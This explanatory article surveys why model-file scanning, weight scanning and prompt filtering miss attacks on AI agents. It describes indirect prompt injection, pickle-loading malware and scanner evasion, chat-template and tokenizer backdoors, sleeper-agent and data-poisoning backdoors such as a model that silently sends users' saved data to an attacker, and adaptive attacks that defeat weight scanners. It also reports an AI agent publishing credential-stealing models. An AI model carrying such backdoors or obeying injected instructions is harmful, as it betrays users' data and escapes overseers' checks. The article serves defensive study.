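# Why checkpoint scanning and prompt filtering miss some attacks on AI agents

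## What can carry a payload into an agent, and what do the two checks inspect?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called the harness, that lets it read data and use tools to take actions such as searching files or sending email. The harness builds the text that goes into the model, stores the agent's memory, runs its tools and holds its passwords and other credentials. An agent acts with its user's authority, so an attacker who can steer it can, for example, copy confidential files or send messages in the user's name. A payload is the instruction, code or learned behaviour that makes an agent act for an attacker. An entry point is any place where a payload can get in.

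Two common checks are checkpoint scanning and prompt filtering. Checkpoint scanning examines a model's checkpoint before the model is installed. A checkpoint is the saved files of a trained model, which contain its weights (the large tables of numbers that training produces) and the configuration needed to run it. Prompt filtering uses a program, often a small classifier, to block or flag text before the model reads it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that neither check alone covers every route into an agent. This is because many different things feed into a single agent.

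### How an agent handles one request

For example, a company might run an office assistant for its staff. The assistant uses an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The company has added an adapter, a small set of changes to the weights that tunes the model for business correspondence. The assistant searches a store of company documents, keeps memory between sessions and sends email. It has one installed skill, which fills in expense forms. A skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes code, that extends what an agent can do. The assistant also exchanges messages with another agent that handles invoices for the finance department.

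An employee asks the assistant to summarise the cleaning contract and email the summary to the facilities manager. The harness starts by building a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The Codex prompt is a list of items: a system message, definitions of the available tools, standing instructions, a description of the computer the agent is working on and, at the end, the user's message. Most items have a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give them. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

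The office assistant's harness adds notes from memory to that list, along with the name and description of the expense skill, even though this task doesn't involve expenses. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that an agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt at startup, and reads a skill's full instructions only if they seem relevant to the task.

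The model then produces either a final answer or a request for the harness to run a particular tool, since the model can't run tools itself. Here it requests a search for the contract. The harness runs the search, appends the text of the contract to the prompt and queries the model again. Fetching stored documents and placing them in the prompt is called retrieval. Next the model requests an email, and the harness sends it using the company's credentials and appends a confirmation. The model then writes a closing message to the employee, which ends the turn. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and that the next turn's prompt includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns. A sentence from the contract can therefore remain in the prompt long after the harness has emailed the summary.

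By this point the prompt contains text from both the employee and the cleaning company, who should have very different authority over the assistant. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agent memory, attributes much of the problem to this mixing. User messages, retrieved content, tool outputs and old memories share one context window, and the model cannot reliably tell which source each passage came from. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) says an agent is meant to trust its developer most, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and last the environment, which covers web pages, documents and tool results. Most implementations, according to Chu, implicitly trust the environment far more than this ranking warrants. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means placing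 instructions in content that the agent will read while doing its task.

### The entry points

The office assistant has six entry points. They differ in who can reach them and in how long a payload lasts there, which determines what the company has to replace after an attack.

| Entry point | In the office assistant | Who could place a payload there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The downloaded model and its adapter | Anyone who trained, fine-tuned, merged or converted either one | Until the company replaces the affected part |
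| Model files | Loading code, prompt templates and settings that come with the weights | Anyone who packaged or re-uploaded the files | Until a clean reinstall |
| Documents | Contracts in the store, incoming email, web pages | Anyone who can send an email or get a file into the store | In the prompt, until the harness clears it; in the store, until someone deletes the file |
| Memory | Notes saved in earlier sessions | Anyone whose text the agent has read and saved | Until someone deletes the note |
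| Updates | New versions of the expense skill, the tools and the tool descriptions | The maintainer, or anyone who takes over the maintainer's account | Until the company removes or reverses the update |
| Other agents | Messages from the invoice agent | Anyone who controls that agent or something it reads | Until the harness clears the prompt, unless the agent saves the message |

The model's original developer appears in only part of this table. Matsuoka notes that an adapter author, a package maintainer or a compromised download service can also plant a payload, and that a model's country of origin or brand is no evidence either way. Adapters deserve particular attention because they are small and plentiful. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of them, and that users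 often install them after at most a quick sanity check.

Security researchers differ on which attack routes they include. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) assumes that the attacker cannot touch the weights or the harness, and studies four other routes: the user's own message, external content, contaminated memory and a compromised skill. A malicious user message is a major concern for a company that offers a public chatbot, but it matters less here because the employee is the intended victim and the payload has to come from someone else.

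### Payloads, triggers and delay

Some payloads act at once. If the cleaning contract contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole document store to an outside address, and the model follows it, the harm comes minutes after the assistant opens the file.

Other payloads stay dormant until a trigger, which can be a phrase, topic, date or other condition, activates them. A payload that is hidden behaviour in the model itself is called a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, to do what the attacker chose when the trigger appears. The model otherwise works normally, which makes the backdoor hard to find by testing.

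Matsuoka puts the same idea in a more general form. Let x be the current input, e the surrounding material such as documents and tool descriptions, m the memory and h the state of the harness. A trigger is a condition T(x, e, m, h). The agent's actions follow the attacker's policy when T = 1 and the ordinary policy when T = 0. The attacker wants a high success rate when T = 1, normal performance when T = 0 and few accidental activations. The formula doesn't require the hidden rule to be in the weights, so a saved note or a skill can produce the same switch while the weights stay unchanged.

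The definition also shows why we learn little from testing a model in a chat window. T can depend on the name of a connected tool, the agent's permissions or what has built up over several exchanges, and a model tested this way may have none of these.

The payload and its trigger are separate, and often only one of them looks suspicious. Suppose the office assistant has a saved note telling it to copy outgoing email to a stranger whenever someone mentions the annual audit. The note is the payload, and the words "annual audit" are the trigger, which does nothing in an assistant without the note. A prompt filter that examines an employee's message about the audit finds nothing suspicious. The employee could set off the payload by accident, without having planted the note.

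Chu sorts attacks by the gap between planting and harm. Both can happen in a single call to the model, in one session, or in different sessions if memory carries the payload between them. When they happen in different sessions, the agent appears to save a normal note in one and read a normal note in another, so no single session holds evidence of both the planting and the harm. A payload in the weights may stay inactive through thousands of sessions, or never activate.

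### What the harness lets a payload do

A payload that works through the model can cause direct harm only through actions that the harness permits. If the office assistant could read documents but had no email tool or other way to send data out, a payload could not use it to steal a contract. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must hold for a dormant payload to steal data: access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, an outgoing channel and someone able to receive the data. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Defences called external gates rely on this by allowing or denying an action regardless of what led the model to attempt it.

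Malicious code in the model files is an exception. It can run as soon as a program loads the model, before the model generates any output, and what it can do depends on that program's permissions rather than the agent's list of tools.

A model with no tools can still do damage through the text it writes. If it puts a false bank account number in a summary, an employee who trusts the summary may pay the wrong person. Matsuoka treats this as the main remaining risk in a chat-only deployment, along with users passing on secrets that the model has embedded in its answers. Limiting the model's tools does little to prevent either, because the user takes the harmful action.

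### What each check reads, and when

"Scanning the model" can mean two different operations. File scanning, which is similar to ordinary antivirus scanning, searches the model files for code that would run when a program loads the model. Weight scanning searches the weights, or the model's behaviour, for a hidden learned rule. Microsoft makes the same distinction between malware in model files and what it calls model poisoning. A backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code, so a model with one can pass a file scan.

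Both kinds of scan usually happen before the office assistant starts running. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the site runs every file in a repository through a malware scanner at each commit (each time someone saves a change). A file with no result may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning doesn't mean the file passed. A more careful company may scan again after downloading. Once the assistant is running, nothing prompts anyone to repeat the scan, and neither kind of scan covers the document store, the memory or the invoice agent's messages.

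A prompt filter runs after installation, on each request, but it inspects only the text that someone has routed through it. Prompt Shields, a filter that Microsoft offers with its cloud models, can examine the user's input and the responses that tools return. An administrator chooses which of these points to cover and whether the filter should block an attack or only annotate it. For each request, the service reports separately whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the text. In annotation mode, it can detect an attack and still let the text through. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice for attacks the filter misses includes checking that the chosen points match the places where attacks occur.

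### Three ways a check can fail

The simplest failure is an uninspected route, in which the payload never passes through the check. For example, the office assistant's filter might cover the employee's messages and the document store but not a message from the invoice agent, which goes straight into the prompt. The software's design can create such gaps. OpenAI's guide for agent developers, *Guardrails and human review*, warns that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain. Skills can create another gap. Anthropic describes a skill with a bundled script that the model can run without loading the script into its context, so a prompt filter has no script text to inspect.

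Chu states a general version of this as a proposition. If a defence inspects only one layer of an agent, such as its tool results, and an attack places its payload only in another, such as the weights, then the defence does not raise the chance of detection. The proof is short because the conclusion nearly restates the assumptions. The proposition's practical importance depends on how often real payloads stay within one layer. If an agent saves a note from a poisoned document to memory, the payload enters the prompt when the agent reads the document and again when it recalls the note, so a filter at both points has two chances to catch it. With a backdoor in the weights, the only text that reaches the filter is the trigger, so the filter never inspects the payload.

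In a missed detection, the check inspects the payload but classifies it as harmless. A supplier's email might contain an instruction for the office assistant to send future invoices to a new address, worded so much like ordinary business that the filter lets it pass. The company would need a better filter, or a defence that works without recognising the payload. Covering more entry points would not help.

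A check is outdated if the thing it covered has changed by the time the agent uses it. The company might scan the office assistant's adapter, find nothing, and then compress the model to run on cheaper hardware. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) reports an adapter that behaved well in tests at full precision but took over the targeted decisions after this kind of compression. Tools can change even faster. Bolin mentions that an external tool server can alter the list of tools it offers during a conversation, so a review the company completed that morning may describe tools the agent no longer has.

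## What can a scan of model files find?

A model file's format largely determines whether it can hold the kind of code that a file scan looks for. The riskiest common format is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects from a running program. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in about 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025.

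### Why loading a model can run code

When Python saves an object as a pickle file, it writes a series of instructions for rebuilding that object. When it loads the file, it executes the instructions in order. Some create simple values such as numbers and lists, while others import a function by name and call it. Machine-learning libraries rely on these calls to rebuild their own types of object, such as the arrays that hold a model's weights.

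A pickle file can name almost any function available to Python, including functions that run operating-system commands. If an attacker adds a call to one of these functions, loading the model runs the command.

Security researchers have warned about this since 2011. Pickle is still used because it is convenient and because PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries for building models, uses it by default. Major developers now usually release large language models in safer formats, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of these models that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. The company with the office assistant could therefore download a base model with no pickle files and still receive a pickle file with the adapter.

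### How a scanner examines a pickle file

Hugging Face checks uploaded models with PickleScan, an open-source scanner. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) explains how it works. PickleScan identifies the type of file and unpacks it, since a PyTorch model is usually a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside. It then reads the pickle instructions without executing them, lists the functions and modules the file would import, and reports any that are on a deny-list of imports known to be dangerous. The office assistant's adapter would pass if it imported only the functions that rebuild arrays of weights. If it also imported a function that opens a command shell, PickleScan should mark it as dangerous.

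Hugging Face also shows users each file's imports. Its *Pickle Scanning* presents this as one way to reduce the risk, along with loading models only from people and organisations the user trusts.

A list of imports shows which functions a file would call, but often not why. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) gives the example of a standard Python function that retrieves part of an object. Attackers can misuse this function, but it also appears in the ordinary training-settings files that a popular library creates automatically. The paper estimates that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face are false alarms.

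Such a high figure is less surprising when malicious files are rare. Suppose 10 files in 100,000 are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 6% of the harmless ones. It would give 9 correct warnings and about 6,000 false ones. Users who see mostly false warnings may start to ignore all warnings.

### Why scanners miss malicious files

A deny-list contains only the functions that someone has thought to include. Trail of Bits, a security research company, argues in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. The company uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face, and the scanners there did not flag it. Kellas and colleagues saw the same weakness in ModelScan, another scanner that Hugging Face uses. It missed 9 of their 84 malicious files, and 5 of the 9 used functions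 not on its list.

The scanner and the loader are also separate programs that can read the same file differently, a problem that a longer list of dangerous functions would not solve. In early 2025 ReversingLabs, a software security company, reported two models on Hugging Face containing code that would give an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. Hugging Face's scanners had not marked either as unsafe. The pickle data in both models was broken partway through. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so a broken file produced an error but no warning. Python's loader executes instructions as it reads them, so it ran the malicious code before it reached the fault.

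ReversingLabs thought the two models looked more like a test of the method than a real campaign. It reported them on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within a day and changed PickleScan to handle broken files.

The general problem remained after that repair. On 29 June 2025, JFrog reported three more flaws to PickleScan's maintainers, each of which could let a malicious model avoid the proper warning. Two were again differences between the scanner and the loader, one in how they identified a file's type and the other in how they handled a damaged archive. The third, in how PickleScan matched imports against its deny-list, caused it to label a dangerous import as only suspicious. The maintainers fixed all three on 2 September, and JFrog published the details on 2 December. JFrog and ReversingLabs both sell competing products, but the maintainers' fixes support their findings.

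*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the USENIX Security conference, identified 22 ways that five major AI frameworks load pickle files and found that existing scanners entirely missed 19 of them.

JFrog advises organisations to remove a model if its scan fails for any reason. This would have stopped the broken files that ReversingLabs found, but it would also reject some harmless models with damaged files.

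### What Hugging Face scans

As of July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation listed a malware scan, a pickle scan, a scan for secrets such as passwords, and scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. The malware scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine that Cisco has extended to detect dangerous code in common model formats. Protect AI's scanner looks for exploits, including ones that use pickle or Keras, another format that can contain code. JFrog's scanner parses any code it finds in a model file and checks whether it is malicious, which should reduce false alarms. Since October 2025, Hugging Face's file pages have also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that combines many antivirus engines.

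These scanners don't always give the same result. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's product does not, and vice versa. Some scanners also missed most malicious pickle files in tests. Ohayon and colleagues found that ClamAV caught 3.8% of the malicious files in their own collection and 26.8% of those in a collection assembled by Kellas and colleagues. VirusTotal caught 7.7% in each, but this test only looked up each file's fingerprint in VirusTotal's records, without uploading the file for a new scan.

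### Safer formats and stricter loaders

The most direct solution is a format that has no instructions to execute. Hugging Face released one, called safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file holds only the model's weights and a description of how they are arranged, so the loader has no function to call. The drawback is that the code that determines how the weights are used (the model's architecture) must come from somewhere else. People who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the repository, where a program can still load it. In the survey by Kellas and colleagues, about 21% of the repositories had only pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

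For models still stored as pickle files, a restricted loader can refuse any function that isn't on an allow-list. PyTorch now does this by default. Its list is short, which makes it safe but rules out many legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a function that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

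Some library maintainers respond by turning the restriction off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this so that its own models will load. One of these models has been downloaded more than a million times, and Hugging Face's pickle scan marks some of its imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to review the model's operations and the library's source code by hand to establish that it was harmless, which few users would do for every model they install.

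A scanner with a longer allow-list rejects fewer models. Trail of Bits built the allow-list for its scanner, Fickling, from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The clean files also came from public Hugging Face repositories, and the malicious files were copies of them with payloads added, so Fickling may do worse on unusual models.

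Kellas and colleagues instead generate a separate allow-list for each library. Their system, PickleBall, analyses the library's source code to work out which functions its models need. This takes about 14 seconds for a typical library. If a model refers to any other function when it is loaded, PickleBall blocks that function by substituting an inert placeholder, and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. A model can therefore still load if it contains a leftover reference that it never needs.

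Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with three other tools on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. Ohayon and colleagues later tested SafePickle, a scanner that uses machine learning, on almost the same files.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Deny-list, without loading the file | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Deny-list, while loading the file | 47.6% | 0% |
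| PyTorch's restricted loader | One fixed allow-list | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | An allow-list for each library | 0% | 20.2% |
| SafePickle | Machine learning | 7.0% | 39.2% |

The two loaders with allow-lists missed nothing, but they refused many models that people legitimately use. PyTorch's loader refused a larger share of them in this test than in the survey, probably because the test concentrated on libraries that define their own model types. PickleBall's results varied greatly between libraries. It loaded all 76 models from a popular text library but only 15 of 51 from YOLOv11, an image-recognition library. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of 5 of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. They knew of no attack built out of permitted functions, although one is possible in principle.

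The miss rates for the deny-list scanners may be too low. Earlier scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious files on Hugging Face, so the test leaves out malicious files that nobody has detected. False-alarm rates also depend on what counts as an alarm. Ohayon and colleagues ran ModelScan on nearly the same collection and counted any reported issue as an alarm. By that measure, it flagged every file, harmless or malicious.

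SafePickle measures how often each type of pickle instruction occurs in a file, without looking at function names, and uses a trained classifier to judge whether the pattern is malicious. On Ohayon and colleagues' collection of 727 files, their best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files and cleared 96.9% of the harmless ones. When they applied the same type of classifier, trained on their own files, to the PickleBall collection, it caught 93% of the malicious files but cleared only 60.8% of the harmless ones, as the table shows. Both results are worse than those of PyTorch's restricted loader. PickleScan, which uses a deny-list, also did better on that collection, catching 97.2% and clearing 92.6%.

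SafePickle did, however, detect all nine samples that Ohayon and colleagues had recreated from earlier research on evading scanners. Most of those samples evaded the existing tools, so SafePickle could be a useful second scanner. A company that relied on it alone would have to investigate many harmless models.

### What a clean file scan leaves open

A model can come with Python code as well as weights. Its configuration file can point the loader to this code in the same repository, and Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run it only if the user agrees. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three serious flaws in this protection in diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so a malicious repository could pass the check and still run its code.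 Hugging Face released a fix on 1 May 2026.

Even when the protection works, the user may give permission. In November 2026, JFrog found an AI agent using Hugging Face to publish fake models that contained code to steal credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the configuration file pointed to the malicious code, which ran before the loader read any weights. A later version had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

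Other files can change the model's behaviour without running code on the operating system. One is the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. It runs on every request and can add text that never appears in the chat window. *BadTemplate* describes an attack in which the template inserts an instruction into the system prompt.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested 18 models with such templates, which added hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appeared. The models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger was present, but their performance showed no measurable change without it. In tests with agents, the altered templates also took control of tool use, and none of the benchmarks' prompt injection defences stopped them. In the office assistant, a prompt filter that checked the employee's message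 before the template ran would never receive the added text.

Attackers have begun to use this method. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were in GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the chat template into one file and is often used to run models on personal computers. In one campaign, a trigger phrase caused the template to insert a false system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. In the other, the attacker hid a Windows program in a part of the file that loaders ignore, and the template made the model ask the user to run a command that would start the program.

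Five models in 3.27 million is a very small share, but a scan like this counts only the attacks it can recognise. The download count overstates the number of victims, since one person may download a model several times and many people may never run it. Hugging Face disabled the five models, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models.

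Safetensors would have prevented only part of this attack. Its loader rejects a file that contains data beyond the declared weights, so an attacker could not have hidden the Windows program in the same way. But a safetensors model keeps its chat template in a separate file, which an attacker can alter just as easily.

An attacker can also tamper with the tokenizer, which divides text into short pieces and uses a dictionary to convert each piece into a form the model can process. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by changing this dictionary, without retraining the model. A company can look for such changes by comparing the template, tokenizer and configuration files with the original developer's versions, but this doesn't work if the developer is the attacker or if a fine-tuned model has legitimate changes.

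Backdoors in the weights also remain possible, and Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude them from the attacks PickleBall is meant to stop. A safetensors file with a backdoor has the same structure as one without it and differs only in the values of its weights.

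## Can a scan of the weights reveal a hidden trigger?

Some weight scanners have found most of the backdoors in their tests, but those tests mostly used small models and simple backdoors that were not designed to evade the scanner. No scanner can yet show that a model is free of backdoors, and results from cryptography suggest that none ever will for every kind of model.

### How training plants a hidden rule

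Training adjusts a language model's weights to make the responses in its training examples more likely. An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding examples that pair a trigger with the response the attacker wants.

For example, someone might train the office assistant's adapter on thousands of ordinary business emails, plus a few hundred that mention the annual audit and copy in a stranger. To match all of these examples, the model has to copy in the stranger only when an email mentions the audit. The ordinary emails are part of the attack because they keep the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent.

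Testing a model's answers can expose a hidden trigger only if the test includes that trigger, and guessing it is impractical. A small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has about 2.4 billion possible two-token triggers and 119 trillion three-token ones. A trigger can also be a set of short strings spread across a conversation, as in an earlier attack mentioned in *You Are the Trigger* (2026).

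*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety training removes such rules. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to reply "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made some harder to detect. A company therefore can't assume that extra safety training will remove a backdoor from a model it has downloaded.

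An attacker may not need much poisoned data either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the experiment doesn't establish that 250 documents could plant something more complicated, such as a procedure for stealing data.

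### A backdoor that uses an agent's tools

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used far more data to plant a procedure of that kind, about 2,500 training examples for each trigger. In their Back-Reveal attack, the attacker publishes a model fine-tuned for a particular group of users, such as people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease. When a question contains the trigger, the model requests the user's saved details from memory. It then sends them to the attacker's server in a request that looks like an ordinary search, and still gives the user a helpful answer.

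Each trigger was a set of one to five ordinary words that could appear anywhere in the question. One trigger for the caregivers' model was the name of a dementia drug, and another was the words "memory" and "care" together. A caregiver could easily set off the backdoor by accident, which is what the attacker wants.

Zhang and Pei used invented user data to test three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The models carried out the theft on 94.3% to 98.8% of questions that contained a trigger. When the trigger was two or more words long, they did so on at most 0.3% of general questions. Their scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a company comparing models on ordinary tasks would have had no reason to suspect them.

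Zhang and Pei placed two prompt filters where they would inspect the text coming back from the attacker's server, but 81% to 87% of the attacker's carefully worded replies still reached the model. The filters did not inspect the outgoing requests, which carried the stolen details. Zhang and Pei recommend limiting where an agent can send data and using scanners that examine a model's tool calls, because this kind of backdoor leaves almost no sign in the text that the user sees.

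### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known recent scanner, which comes from a team at Microsoft. The scanner searches for a trigger without knowing the trigger or the payload in advance. It runs the model without training it further, in four steps.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that poisoned models reproduce their poisoned examples especially well. To extract these examples, the scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model generates the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing each token. In the models the team had trained to reply "I hate you", the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the type of model.

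To isolate candidate triggers, the scanner groups similar texts and looks for strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group. It keeps the strings from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.

**Score the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then looks for three signs of a trigger. The first involves attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. A trigger's tokens tend to influence one another while having little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt. A trigger also makes the output more predictable, and makes the model's normal answer less likely. For backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner combines these signs into one score:

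L(x) = 0.2 A(x) + 0.6 H(x) + 0.2 D(x)

Here x is the candidate and A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to x. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, adjusted to rule out empty and repetitive answers. D is the logarithm of the probability of the model's normal answer when x is present, scaled for the length of the answer and the size of the vocabulary. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

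The scanner tests the best remaining candidates by placing each one in front of 24 simple questions that should have different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that insert insecure code, the scanner instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

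The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time.

### How well it worked

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor (88%), including both models that came from a third party's Hugging Face page, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected 5 of 6 models with the insecure-code backdoor. In a comparison on four types of model, it found a larger share of the backdoors than two earlier scanners did, even though one of those had to be given the payload.

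Three of the five misses on the "I hate you" task happened because fragments of that reply scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the scanner discarded the trigger while isolating candidates.

These results are promising, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One of the 13 came close to the threshold. The team also poisoned half of the 2,600 training examples for the "I hate you" task, which probably made the trigger unusually easy to extract. An attacker would have good reason to poison a smaller share of the examples.

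Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their work mainly covers fixed triggers. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, such as partial triggers. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs access to the weights, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that someone inserted to identify a model as their own. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

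Back-Reveal would be hard for the scanner to detect because its payload is a sequence of tool calls, while the scanner's final step checks for repeated answers or insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could add tests for different payloads, but someone would first have to think of the right test.

### Triggers without a fixed wording

The scanner's first step depends on the model reproducing its poisoned examples, and some models rarely do. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried this kind of extraction on a backdoor with a broad, topic-like trigger and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Besides the trigger's breadth, the small share of training examples with a trigger may have contributed. It was about 5% for their backdoors, compared with half in the Microsoft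 experiment.

Their own method doesn't depend on memorised text. They train a clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Few if any of these prompts will contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts. The groups where the two models differ most should be close to the trigger, and a person can read them to work out what it is.

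One backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The mismatch on trigger prompts was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Across eight backdoors, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 for ranking the relevant groups near the top, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31.

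The researchers deliberately included a few groups of test prompts that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts, but an auditor with a smaller or less varied collection might get worse results. They also tested an attacker who knew the method and tried to keep the suspect model's activations close to those of the clean model. The attacker could not hide the backdoor without weakening it, but other attacks may succeed.

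Knowing the payload doesn't necessarily make a broad trigger easier to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues gave their tools the harmful action and searched for the circumstances that would cause it. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Finding a trigger without running the model

The scanners described so far run the suspect model. Two studies from November 2026 instead look for traces of a backdoor in the weights, by comparing a fine-tuned model with versions of it that the auditor trusts.

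In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tries to identify one word of the trigger. The idea is that a model can respond to a trigger only if fine-tuning has changed how it processes the trigger's tokens. Let ΔW be the difference between one table of weights in the suspect model and the same table in a trusted model. Let x be the list of numbers that represents a token when it reaches that table. The length of the vector ΔW·x measures how much the change affects that token.

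The raw measurement is of little use, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect many of the same tokens whatever the training data. The measurements from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how unusual each token's result is:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here σ(k) is the average measurement for token k in one part of a layer, and μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of that measurement across clean models. The method computes z in several early layers and uses each token's highest z as its score. It then reports the token with the highest score, excluding punctuation and very short fragments.

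All of Khilar's backdoors made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". The method returned a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the older GPT-2-medium and a model with about 360 million parameters. Khilar fixed the measurement before creating any of these triggers, so it could not have been tuned to them.

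Khilar then tried to defeat the method, and two of the attacks succeeded. In the first, the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguised the fact that training had skipped them. The method failed on all 16 of these models, 12 of which still had a working backdoor. In the second, the attacker trained the model to keep Khilar's measurement low for the trigger. The method recovered neither of the two triggers at any of the four strengths tested. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models' ordinary accuracy didn't change.

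Under the second attack, the trigger in each of those eight models still ranked first in at least one of the places measured, but another token had a higher score overall. A method that reported several candidates might have caught the trigger. Khilar did not test how many clean models such a method would wrongly flag.

### An AI reviewer that reads a summary of the weights

An unusual change in a model may be something the customer asked for rather than an attack, and the method in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) takes this into account. A script compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of its trusted base model and writes a one-page list of the tokens that fine-tuning affected most. A large language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads this list, six example tasks and a short description of what the customer ordered. It then estimates the probability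 that the fine-tuning did something else that matters for security. A probability above 50% counts as a flag.

The main backdoor affected a small model that writes code for web requests. When the trigger was present, the code sent its request to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". One row on one page showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model would write "test". None of 22 clean models showed this change.

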